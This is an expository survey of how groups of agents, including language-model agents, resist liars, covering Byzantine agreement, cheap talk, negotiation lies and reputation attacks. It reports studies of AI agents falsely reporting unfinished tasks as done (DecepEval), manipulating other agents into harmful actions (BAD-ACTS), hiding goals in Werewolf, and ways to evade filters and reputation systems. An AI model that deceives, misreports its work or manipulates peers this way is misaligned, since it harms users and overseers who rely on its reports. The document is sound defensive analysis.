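In general, a group needs more than three times as many agents as liars, so it takes four agents to withstand one liar, seven to withstand two and ten to withstand three. The proof builds on the result that three generals cannot withstand one traitor. Suppose six generals could withstand two traitors. Anna, Ben and Cara could then each play the parts of two of the six. If one of them were a traitor, that person would control only two parts, so the method for six would let the other two people agree, which contradicts the result for three. Lamport and colleagues also proved that rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, needs just as many generals.

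The median of five readings is enough to withstand two liars if all the agents have the same five readings, but making sure they do requires seven agents. These must be seven separate agents, so the bound fails if one agent poses as many.

Signatures that nobody can forge lower the number of generals needed to withstand a traitor. If Cara is the traitor, she can't fake Anna's signature on an order to retreat and show it to Ben. If Anna is the traitor and signs two different orders, Ben and Cara can compare them, see that she is a traitor, and follow a rule they settled beforehand, such as to retreat. With signatures and enough rounds of messages, the loyal generals can agree on what the commander ordered, however many traitors there are.

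But a signature shows who sent a reading, not whether it is true. Honest agents must still outnumber liars to keep the median within the range of honest readings, so a group needs at least five agents to withstand two liars. The agents also need to notice when an expected message is missing, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. Otherwise, a liar could hold up the decision by staying silent.

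Agents can also agree on false data. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty device supplies a meaningless value, their methods only ensure that every computer uses the same meaningless value. They recommend using several devices for important data, such as several radars for a missile defence system. This helps only if the devices fail independently. If all five river gauges have the same manufacturing fault and read a metre too low, five honest agents can exchange their readings without error and still agree to keep a flooded bridge open.

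### Language models with a liar among them

The theory shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents that are only told to cooperate may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. They ran on two small Qwen3 models and had up to 50 rounds to make proposals and vote to stop.

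Without any liars, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended with all the agents agreeing on one of their starting numbers. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 per cent. Warning the larger model's agents about possible liars, when there were none, reduced their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

Real liars made agreement rarer still. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four of them to eight honest agents, the groups seldom settled on an invalid number but often ran out of time. The stopping rule may have contributed, because two thirds of all the agents had to vote to stop. With four liars voting to continue, a group could stop only if all eight honest agents voted to stop in the same round. False data can therefore block a group's decision, which may be enough for a liar that benefits from delay.

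A simple program can do better than the agents' own judgement. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a small Llama model. The general bound implies that such a group should withstand seven liars. The honest agents agreed in seven of ten runs with no liars, one of ten with two liars and three of ten with four.

Anand and Pappas then had a program remove the most extreme proposals before the agents saw them, as many from each end as there were liars. The honest agents now agreed in every run with two or four liars. They also did so when the program was set for six liars and there were actually four, two or none, so a group doesn't need to know the exact number. However, the liars were told to push towards the extremes, which the program removes. A liar whose proposals stayed within the range of the honest agents' proposals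 could get past it.

A program can't sort written answers from lowest to highest, so agents need another way to decide which to discard. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested two methods in groups of seven. Four agents ran on a strong model, two ran on a weaker one, and the seventh was an adversary that claimed to be completely confident. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent able to write to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85 to 17 per cent when the agents relied on each sender's stated confidence. It barely changed, from 83 to 82 per cent, when each agent scored the answers itself, dropped the worst and then revised its own. On mathematics problems, scoring the answers also protected the strong agents, but the weaker ones improved more when they relied on stated confidence.

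Agents can score an answer only if they can check it. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which an object moved from place to place. The agents had to work out where it ended up, and at least one group of three always had enough information between them to do so. The experiment used 120 stories and three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. When all the agents were honest, a majority chose the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs. When one agent knew the final location and lied about it, a majority of the other four chose the right place in only 14.17 per cent. In about half of the failures the majority chose the false location, and in the rest there was no agreement.

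Honest agents kept repeating the lie after the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made false majorities rarer but didn't help the groups find the truth. One liar among five is within the general bound, but that bound is about whether the agents can all obtain the same reports. A majority vote on those reports is reliable only if enough honest agents saw the same thing, and these agents had seen different things. The models also did little or no reasoning before they answered, which may have made them easier to mislead.

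In conversation, a larger group does surprisingly little to protect honest agents from an adversary. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compared a group of ten, where the adversary wrote a tenth of the messages, with a pair, where it wrote half of them. The honest agents' private answers were only slightly better in the group of ten.

### Who can write to whom

A dishonest agent can also use false messages to get other agents to do things it can't do itself. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic built a benchmark called BAD-ACTS to test this (*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, 2025). It has five simulated environments and 238 harmful actions, such as putting a security flaw into a program or buying something without the user's permission. In each run, one agent did its normal job but had secret instructions to manipulate another agent into carrying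 out one of these actions.

The environments differed in who could write to whom. In travel planning, any agent could write to any other. In code writing and personal assistance, a central agent handled the communication. A simulated financial newspaper had a hierarchy, and agents in a debate spoke in a fixed order. With most models, attacks succeeded less often in the centralised and hierarchical environments than in travel planning.

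This could be because a central agent can stop a suspicious request before it reaches anyone else. But the structures also differed in their tasks, tools and harmful actions, and travel planning may offer easier targets than code writing. Researchers would have to run the same tasks under several structures to measure the effect of structure itself. A central agent is also a weak point, because it can mislead everyone if it is dishonest.

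In the 2025 results, the attacker got a security flaw into code in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, but got other agents to impersonate a celebrity or institution in only 6 to 26 per cent. A later revision of the paper gives overall attack success rates of 40 to 90 per cent. Larger models were often easier to manipulate than smaller ones from the same company.

Warning all the agents about harmful requests did not reliably help, and with the model Mistral-Nemo attacks succeeded about a quarter more often. A guardian agent that read messages in transit and could end the run worked better. It reduced successful attacks by 27 per cent with GPT-4.1 and by 63 per cent with Mistral-Nemo, but it also ended about 5 per cent of runs in which no agent was dishonest. If 10 runs in 1,000 contain an adversary, such a guardian would stop about 50 runs that have no adversary and at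 most 10 that do.

### False reports that a task is done

If an agent reports unfinished work as finished, other agents may build on that work. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of deception, measures how often agents misreport what they know about their own work. For example, an agent may claim to have downloaded a file after its tool reported that the file does not exist. The error message is explicit, so the claim is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

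DecepEval has 1,532 tasks from 28 professional fields, each in two versions. One version has routine instructions, and the other adds a reason or opportunity to deceive: a threat (such as replacement), a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflicting goal. Xu and colleagues tested nine models and used another model, Claude Fable 5, to judge the results. Its judgments matched human volunteers' in 97 per cent of a sample of 100.

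| Type of task | Deception with routine instructions (average) | Deception with an inducement (average) | Range across models with an inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% | 27–81% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% | 11–68% |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31% | 87% | 48–100% |

An agent that is honest under routine instructions may deceive when given an inducement. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 per cent of cases with routine instructions and in 99.6 per cent with an inducement. In the tool tasks, rewards led to the most deception in eight of the nine models. But Claude Opus 5 deceived less often when inducements were combined, in 19.3 per cent of cases with four inducements compared with 58.7 per cent with one. It refused more often with four, perhaps because the manipulation was more obvious.

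Xu and colleagues suggest that deception was less common in coding because tests can expose a false claim. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 68 per cent of the coding tasks with an inducement but 36 per cent of the tool tasks. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so the percentages don't show how often agents deceive in ordinary work. The tasks didn't put agents against rivals, but agents with conflicting goals will often face similar temptations, because a false report may win them a reward or hide a failure from a competitor.

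In the tool tasks, the tool's output contradicted the false report. A group can therefore protect itself by having tools send signed results directly to everyone who needs them, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

### Why copies of one model are poor witnesses

Majority votes and medians work only if enough of the agents are right. The easiest way to add agents is to run more copies of the same model, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. If ten copies share an error, they count as ten faulty agents, even if none of them is lying.

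If the errors of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. This equals N when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. By this formula, thirty copies are worth between 1.8 and 1.03 independent agents.

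In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. For a typical model, thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and combining them reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent. If the answers had been independent and free of shared bias, the error would have fallen by at least 74 per cent. Taking the median doesn't solve this, because if all thirty estimates are ten times too high, the median is too.

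Discussion can make such a group look more reliable than it is. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the estimates by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) likewise found that debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer.

Different models provide only slightly more independent evidence than copies of the same model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, though nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that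 answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

None of the models in these two tests was trying to mislead the others, and using different models may help more when one is. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports that adding an honest agent from another model family to a group with an adversary reduced the damage in every setting tested. On factual questions, separate evidence probably helps more than a different model. For example, two agents with gauges at different points on the river have more information than twenty that read the same gauge.

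### What protection costs

The method that let Ben, Cara and Dan agree takes nine messages, three from Anna and two from each of the others. The number rises steeply when the group has to withstand more liars:

| Liars | Agents needed | Rounds of messages | Messages to share one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

If seven agents each share one reading, they send 1,092 messages in total. They can combine many of these, but they can't avoid the extra rounds. Lamport and colleagues believe that any solution requires a lot of communication unless the group can rule out some kinds of failure. Engineers often assume, for instance, that a computer may stop responding but will never respond incorrectly. This assumption may be reasonable for machines with one owner, but not for agents that gain by lying.

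Checking written answers requires more calls to a language model. In the method that Lee and colleagues tested, n agents that revise their answers for T rounds make n(1 + 2T) calls. Seven agents revising for three rounds make 49 calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

Spot checks may take less work when somebody can verify the reports later. Suppose an agent that falsely reports a task as done gains 2 if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does. If the group checks a share p of all reports, the agent's expected gain from lying is 2(1 − p) − 10p. This is negative when p is above one sixth, so checking slightly more than one report in six is enough to deter the agent. The group must be able to enforce the penalty, which it can't do if the agent can return under a new name. Spot checks also come too late for some data. A false river reading could put a van in the water before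 anybody checks it, so the bridge may justify using seven agents and their thousand messages.

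## False claims about the environment and about one's own goals

The methods that let a group agree despite liars need several agents that can observe the same thing, but often only one can. If the ferry agent has the only gauge upstream, the other four can't outvote it, because they have no readings to compare with its report. They also can't observe what the ferry agent wants, but they can consider what it would gain by misleading them and use that to judge how much of its report to believe.

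### How much a biased speaker can convey

Cheap talk consists of messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a well-informed sender can tell a receiver through such messages. In the standard example, the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the sender knows the state. The receiver chooses an action, also a number, and wants it to equal the state. The sender wants the action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount b, called its bias. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the action it wanted.

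Let the state be the share of tomorrow for which the bridge has to stay closed. The other agents want to close it for exactly that long. The ferry agent wants it closed for a tenth of a day longer, so b = 0.1, and all the agents know this.

The others can't rely on exact reports from the ferry agent, because it does better by adding 0.1 more than whatever they subtract. If they believed every number, it would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. If they subtracted 0.1 from each report, it would add 0.2.

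A rough report can work. Suppose the ferry agent says only "short" or "long", and the others take these to mean that the state is below or above a cut-off t.

1. If the others hear "short", they know only that the state is between 0 and t, so they close the bridge for t/2. If they hear "long", they close it for (1 + t)/2.
2. When the state is exactly t, the ferry agent must be indifferent between the two words. If it preferred "long", it would also say "long" for states slightly below t, and the words would no longer mean what the others think.
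3. At state t, the ferry agent wants a closure of t + b. It is indifferent if this is halfway between the two closures, so t + b = t/2 + 1/4.
4. The cut-off is therefore t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the two closures are 0.15 and 0.65. If the state is 0.2, the ferry agent wants a closure of 0.3. It truthfully says "short" because 0.15 is closer than 0.65 to the closure it wants. The others can believe it because the only lie available would lead to a much longer closure than the ferry agent wants.

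As the bias grows, the cut-off falls, reaching 0 at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the ferry agent would say "long" whatever the state, so its report conveys nothing. With a smaller bias, the agent can use more words, each covering an interval of states. Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) derive the general rule that neighbouring intervals differ in length by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, so at most two fit. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven fit.

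Both sides lose by the vagueness:

| What the others learn (bias 0.1) | Their average loss | The ferry agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Whether the state is below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact state | 0 | 0.010 |

The ferry agent would itself be better off if it could commit to telling the exact truth. It can't, because the others know it would gain by exaggerating once they believed it. *Truth and Deception* (2026) considers senders that dislike leaving the receiver with false beliefs. In a special case of its model, too, any talk that conveys some information leaves both sides better off than talk that conveys none.

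Even the rough report isn't guaranteed, because Dean points out that "babbling" is always stable too. The sender speaks at random and the receiver ignores the message, so neither has a reason to change. The words are only conventions, and the sender and receiver could use the names of football teams instead.

Cheap talk can achieve much more when nobody gains by lying. In another of Dean's examples, villagers decide whether to join a hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins. Success is worth 1 to each of them. Each villager loses a different amount by hunting, between 0 and slightly more than 1, and only that villager knows how much. Without talk, those who would lose the most stay at home, which makes success less likely, so those who would lose slightly less stay at home too, and so on until nobody hunts.

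If the villagers first say "yes" or "no", and hunt only if everyone says "yes", none of them gains by lying. A villager whose cost is above 1 doesn't want to hunt, so she has no reason to say "yes". One whose cost is below 1 does want to hunt, and saying "no" would prevent it. With five villagers and costs of up to 1.1, the hunt takes place 62 per cent of the time.

### Language models that give their bias away

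Language models given the sender's role are much less vague than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, told eight models the state, their bias and how the payoffs worked, and asked each for a message to the receiver. With a bias of 0.12, the theory allows only two intervals, which convey 18 per cent of the information about the state. The models' messages conveyed 82 per cent on average. (This average leaves out a Llama model that often failed to follow the required format.)

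The models typically stated the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to pairs of messages and true numbers, so it learned to subtract the bias, and the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling them to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

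The reasoning models were able to be vague. When the prompt stated how many intervals the theory allows, they named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, while the other models almost never did.

These results are reassuring only if the receiver knows the sender's bias. A receiver that thinks the ferry agent is neutral will keep the bridge closed too long, even if the agent exaggerates consistently. The messages were also single reports, so the models could not learn that the receiver was correcting for their bias and respond by exaggerating more.

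### Lying about what one wants

An agent that makes a false claim about its own goals in a negotiation can shift work or risk onto the other side. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show this with a variant of their example of two agents that disagree about one block but both want two others swapped. In the variant, achieving the whole goal is worth 10 units of work to each agent, which is also how much work it would take to achieve alone. If both are honest, each does 2 units of work on the swap. They then toss a fair coin, and the winner does another 2 units on the disputed block. Each agent's expected gain is ½ × (10 − 2) − 2 = 2.

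Suppose agent A knows what B wants and pretends to be less particular about the swap. It says that the swapped blocks could stand in any of several places, which would make its goal cheaper to achieve alone. The negotiation treats that cost as the goal's worth, so A's goal now seems to be worth 8. The agents then set the odds of the coin toss so that both appear to gain equally. If A wins with probability q, this requires

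q(8 − 2) − 2 = (1 − q)(10 − 2) − 2,

which gives q = 4/7. B now expects 1 3/7, and A appears to expect the same. But A's goal is really worth 10, so it expects 4/7 × (10 − 2) − 2 = 2 4/7. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein's text puts the cost of the claimed goal at 6, but their sums use 8. With 6, A would win two times out of three and expect 3 1/3.)

A can lie safely because B insists on having the swapped blocks in their original place, which is where A wants them too. The lie moves 4/7 from B to A and leaves the total at 4, so the 2005 classification would count it as competition.

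The group loses when both agents understate how much their goals are worth. If each claimed its goal was worth only 5, each would appear to expect ½ × (5 − 2) − 2 = −0.5 from the fair coin toss. They would reject the deal and get 0 instead of 2.

### Which rules take away the gain

Changing the kind of deal doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider four kinds: a fixed joint plan, a joint plan with a lottery over the roles, cooperation followed by a coin toss, and a coin toss after which both agents work on the winner's goal. In one example, an agent gains by lying under all four. Two honest agents would share eight operations equally, and each would gain 4. If one agent, A, instead claims an easier goal that it could achieve alone in two operations, A does two and the other agent, B, does six. A then gains 6 and B gains 2. The only arrangement of blocks that satisfies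 both B's goal and A's invented one also satisfies A's real goal, so B unknowingly helps A achieve it.

Even if the agents have no task in common, A can claim that some easy alternative would satisfy it just as well, when that alternative is of no use to it. If accommodating the alternative would be more work for both agents than achieving A's real goal, they will pursue the real goal. A still gets better odds in the coin toss, because its goal appears to be worth less. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, this raises A's expected gain from 2 to 2 4/7, as in the earlier case.

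They could not find any rule that makes honesty the best choice when goals are hidden and one agent's actions can achieve another's goals as a side effect. Without such side effects, hiding a goal often no longer helps the agent that hides it. Suppose two couriers, A and B, negotiate over who delivers which letters. If A conceals a letter to seem less busy, B can't deliver it by accident, so A has to make that trip itself.

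When agents know each other's goals but not how much those goals are worth, a rule can limit the harm from false claims. Suppose each agent could achieve its goal alone with 8 units of work, a joint plan would achieve both goals with 8 units in total, and each goal is really worth 12 units to its agent. The agents declare what their goals are worth, and the deal divides the work so that their apparent gains are equal. If both are honest, each does 4 units. If A declares 8 instead of 12, A does only 2 units and B does 6.

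But A can't safely declare less than 8, because it would then be saying that its goal isn't worth pursuing alone. The rule would then let B make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or go ahead without A. Both agents therefore falsely declare 8, and each contributes 4, just as if they had told the truth.

This works less well if each goal is really worth only 6, so that neither agent would pursue its goal alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two versions of the rule. The strict version ends the negotiation if both agents declare less than 8, so they lose a deal from which each would have gained 2. The tolerant version lets them continue, but if B honestly declares 6, A can declare 2. A's share of the plan's cost is then 2 and it gains 4, while B's share is 6 and it gains nothing. If both declare 2, there is no deal, because the plan costs 8 and their declared values total only 4. A designer has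 to choose between rejecting some good deals and rewarding agents that understate what their goals are worth.

### One lying scout among four

A listener has a better chance of catching a liar if other agents can see some of the same facts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported how well its models catch a liar without being warned. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of this world, with some overlap. One of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions.

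Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages the scouts' reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout's reports as soon as two others contradict it. Suppose the northern road takes 40 minutes and the southern one 35, and the liar says that the northern road takes 20. If two honest scouts report 40, the average is about 33, so a listener that trusts everyone takes the slower northern road, while one that has identified the liar takes the southern road.

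As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route in about 85 per cent of decisions, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to the performance of a listener that knew from the start who the liar was.

The scripted liar was easier to catch than a clever one would be, because it lied at a constant rate and honest scouts sometimes saw the same facts. An agent pursuing its own goals could tell the truth whenever another agent might contradict it, and lie only about what it alone could see.

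### A fact that only one member knows

Anthropic's other experiment tested whether groups would believe a member who was right. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted for one. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual members knew other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one.

Suppose all four members know the same three good things about candidate X, and each knows a different good thing about candidate Y. To each of them, X leads by three to one, but if they pool what they know, Y leads by four to three.

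Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in between 17 and 36 per cent, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing or using the facts rather than at judging them. The agents had no conflicting goals or reason to lie. Researchers had found the same failure in groups of people, where members keep quiet about what only they know, or give way once a consensus has formed. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) had already proposed such tasks as a test for groups of language models.

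More suspicion would help the listener with the scouts, because a report that no other scout supports is often the lie. It would hurt the group choosing a candidate, where the evidence the group is missing comes from a report that no other member supports. Anthropic concludes that making a model generally more or less trusting would fix one problem and make the other worse.

An agent could tell the two situations apart by checking whether others contradict the claim. Honest scouts contradict the liar, whereas the other members of the hiring group don't know the fact. The agent could therefore discount claims that others contradict and look into claims that nobody else can confirm. To do this, it must know who could have seen what. This policy also gives a liar a reason to invent facts that only the liar could have known.

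Training agents to resist deceivers involves a similar trade-off. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated 150 agents trying to reach destinations in New York. Another 100 agents, which looked no different, tried to persuade them to take routes past billboards. All 250 ran on a small Qwen model. Over ten rounds of training, the share of travellers that reached their destinations rose from 46.0 to 57.3 per cent. But even in the safest round, 70.7 per cent passed a billboard, and more travellers reached their destinations in a different round.

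The travellers rejected more than 90 per cent of the immediate suggestions to go to a billboard. Most of the damage came later or less directly, so rejecting each suspicious request was not enough. Sinha and colleagues counted every traveller that passed a billboard, including any that would have done so without bad advice, so their figure of 70.7 per cent may overstate the effect of deception.

### Teammates with different goals

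Agents have more trouble knowing whom to suspect when the deceiver is on their own team. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Even More Deception*, using Werewolf, a game in which two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, a villager called the Seer can learn another player's role, and a villager called the Doctor can protect one player. Each day all the players talk and vote to expel someone. The researchers gave one player a different goal, which was either to care only about its own survival or to secretly want the other side to win. They used four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

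The villagers won about 71 per cent of games when everyone wanted their own team to win. One selfish villager reduced this by about 14 percentage points on average, although with so few games most of the individual differences could have been due to chance. A villager working for the werewolves reduced it more, by up to 57 points when that villager was the Seer, whose claims the others had good reason to believe.

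Selfish villagers did not survive significantly more often than loyal ones, so they hurt their team for little or no gain. This comes close to the definition of an adversarial action. Selfish Doctors running on Qwen protected themselves 38 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for loyal ones. Selfish Seers revealed their role or what they had discovered in only 37 per cent of their statements, compared with 53 per cent for loyal Seers. A member's hidden goal can therefore harm a group even if that member never says anything false.

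The other players had little evidence of who had a different goal. The models' private reasoning differed clearly depending on their goal, and so did the votes of players working for the other side, but their public statements looked much the same. Even when the researchers regularly asked whether somebody might have a different goal, the players mostly failed to identify that player. The researchers compared the statements for overall similarity of wording and subject but did not check whether each claim was true, so a careful reader with a complete record might find contradictions that the comparison missed.

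### Checks, fines and repeated dealing

If the ferry agent can show a gauge record that it can't forge, it can convince the others even though they don't trust it. Suppose it can either show the record or stay silent. It shows the record when the river is high enough to require a closure for the whole day. The others will then take silence to mean a shorter closure, so the agent does better to show the next highest reading too. The same reasoning applies to each lower reading in turn, until the others can infer from silence that the reading is among the lowest.

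This no longer works if the gauge sometimes fails, because an agent with a low reading can then claim that it has no record. Checking also uses resources. In the example with a bias of 0.1, perfect information would benefit the others by 0.031 on average, so a check that uses more than that isn't worth making. And no gauge can show what an agent wants. An agent could offer records of its past choices as evidence of its goals, but these may reveal information it has good reason to keep from a rival.

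Where the truth comes out later, spot checks backed by fines can deter the ferry agent from lying too. If the others acted on exact reports, it could gain at most 0.01 from a lie, so it would be enough to check one report in eight and fine the agent 0.1 for a lie. The ferry agent would benefit from this arrangement, because it would tell the truth, pay no fines and reduce its average loss from 0.041 to 0.010. It therefore has a reason to offer a deposit that it forfeits if a check exposes a lie.

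A fine that increases with the size of the lie may still leave some reports vague. In the model from *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders exaggerate, but the receiver can work out the truth when the state is low. When the state is high, the exaggerated reports reach the top of the scale, so different states produce the same report. Fines also punish honest mistakes if the gauge is inaccurate, and they fail if the liar can disappear before anyone checks. A fine for false statements would not affect the selfish Seer, because it did its damage by keeping quiet.

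An agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly has a reason to protect its credibility. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly and care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one. It allows only punishments that the two would not both prefer to call off. In a single round, a bias of 0.25 or more leaves the receiver with no information and a loss of 0.083. In the repeated game, the receiver's loss can be as low as about 0.017, roughly four fifths less, even when the bias is extremely large. This reduction depends on the agents caring about later rounds, which an agent created for a single task has no reason to do.

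Agents that meet repeatedly can also compare what others announce with what they then do. In *MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions*, Ružejnikov and Guy (2025) describe a robot that falsely says it will explore a valuable area. A second robot believes it and goes elsewhere, so neither explores the area. Ružejnikov and Guy propose that an agent combine others' announcements with its own estimate of their behaviour, and give the announcements less weight when the two differ. They haven't tested this method, and it can't help the second robot the first time it is deceived.

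An agent can also tell the truth at first so that others believe a later lie. Some Seers in Werewolf reported real discoveries, then used the trust they had gained to accuse innocent players. Suppose honesty earns an agent 1 per round and it expects another 15 rounds. A single lie that earns it 20 is then worth more than the 15 it would lose with its reputation. The other agents can protect themselves by relying on its word for small decisions and checking its claims whenever a lie could earn it more than 15.

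## False claims about other agents

An agent can use past dealings to judge whether to believe a partner, but with a stranger it has to rely on what others report. Many groups collect these reports in a reputation system, which turns them into scores that members use to decide whom to deal with and whom to punish. An agent that can corrupt the scores can make a whole group avoid a rival or trust an accomplice.

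### Ten false complaints

Suppose customers report whether each delivery went well, and a courier's score is its share of good reports. Customers hire only couriers that score at least 0.7. Courier B has 18 good reports out of 20, a score of 0.9. Its rival C then files ten false complaints. B now has 18 good reports out of 30, a score of 0.6, and loses all its customers.

The customers lose too, though they don't know it. Suppose a customer gains 10 when a delivery goes well and loses 10 when it goes wrong. B succeeds nine times in ten, so its customers can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 per delivery. C succeeds three times in four, so its customers can expect only 5. If B's 40 monthly deliveries all go to C, the customers lose 120 a month. If couriers make a profit of 2 per delivery, C gains 80 a month and B loses the same amount.

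Six of C's ten complaints would have been enough to bring B below 0.7, to 18 out of 26, or 0.69. After all ten, B needs ten more good reports in a row to get back to 0.7, and it can't earn them because nobody hires it.

False praise takes more reports than false criticism. A courier that succeeds half the time and has 10 good reports out of 20 needs 14 invented good reports to pass the threshold. Its new customers then gain nothing on average from a delivery. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, calls the two attacks "collusive slandering" and "collusive boosting" when several users carry them out together, and describes them as particularly hard to detect. An agent with several false names can carry out either attack alone.

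An agent can also block a rival with little effort by slandering it, if the group punishes its members based on reports. For example, if firms that share a bridge send anyone accused of breaking the timetable to the back of the queue for a month, one firm can delay a rival with a single false message, and the other firms will enforce the delay.

A system can make slander more expensive by accepting reports only from agents that have completed a deal with the accused. If a delivery costs 6, C has to pay B 36 for six deliveries before it can complain about them. But C still gains 80 in the first month alone.

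### Weighting reports by the reporter's standing

A system can also give more weight to reports from agents that others trust. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applies this idea to file-sharing networks, whose users download files directly from one another and sometimes get fakes. It works as follows:

1. Each agent counts its satisfactory downloads from every other agent and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It replaces negative results with zero.
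2. It divides each result by the sum of all its results, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. An agent that trusts nobody gives its trust to a few "pre-trusted" agents, such as the network's founders.
3. The system adds up the trust each agent receives, weighted by the standing of the agents that give it. It repeats this step until the numbers settle.

In symbols, if c_ij is the trust that agent i gives to agent j, each round updates j's standing t_j to

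(1 − a) × (c_1j t_1 + c_2j t_2 + … + c_nj t_n) + a p_j.

Here p_j is j's share of the trust reserved for pre-trusted agents, and a is the weight of that reserve. Each agent gets one score, and the scores add up to 1. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Agents then choose whom to download from with probability proportional to score, except that a tenth of the choices go to agents with a score of zero, so that newcomers get a chance.

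This makes C's complaints largely ineffective. Negative results are counted as zero, so an agent that complains can only withhold its own trust, and ten strangers with no standing have none to withhold. The drawback is that an agent with a terrible record looks the same as one with no record.

False praise is harder to deal with. Suppose agents P and Q are honest, and P is pre-trusted. P gives three quarters of its trust to Q and one quarter to X, which once sent P a good file. Q gives all its trust to P. X and Y can give each other all their trust, even though Y has never done anything useful for anyone.

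| | P | Q | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X gives its trust to P, a = 0.2 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| X and Y praise each other, a = 0.2 | 38% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| X and Y praise each other, a = 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% for X and Y together | |

Without the reserve, trust flows from P to X in every round and never comes back, so X and Y end up with all of it. With the reserve, a fifth of all trust returns to P each round, but the ring still nearly doubles X's standing and gives Y almost as much as Q has. X and Y would have received no trust if P had never trusted X.

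Kamvar and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. When 40 per cent of agents always sent fake files and praised one another, about 87 per cent of downloads were fakes if agents chose sources at random, and about 10 per cent if they used EigenTrust. Even without malicious agents, 5 per cent of downloads were bad because users made mistakes. A group that sends only fakes can't earn trust from outside agents. Groups that sent good files half the time did more damage, and 28 per cent of downloads were fakes even with EigenTrust.

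The most efficient attack used "spies", which sent only good files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices that sent only fakes. X is a spy of this kind. For every 500 good files they supplied, the attackers got about 5,000 fakes into circulation, twice as many as when each agent mixed good files with fakes. EigenTrust relies on the assumption that agents that provide good files also report honestly, but spies provide good files and falsely report that their accomplices are trustworthy.

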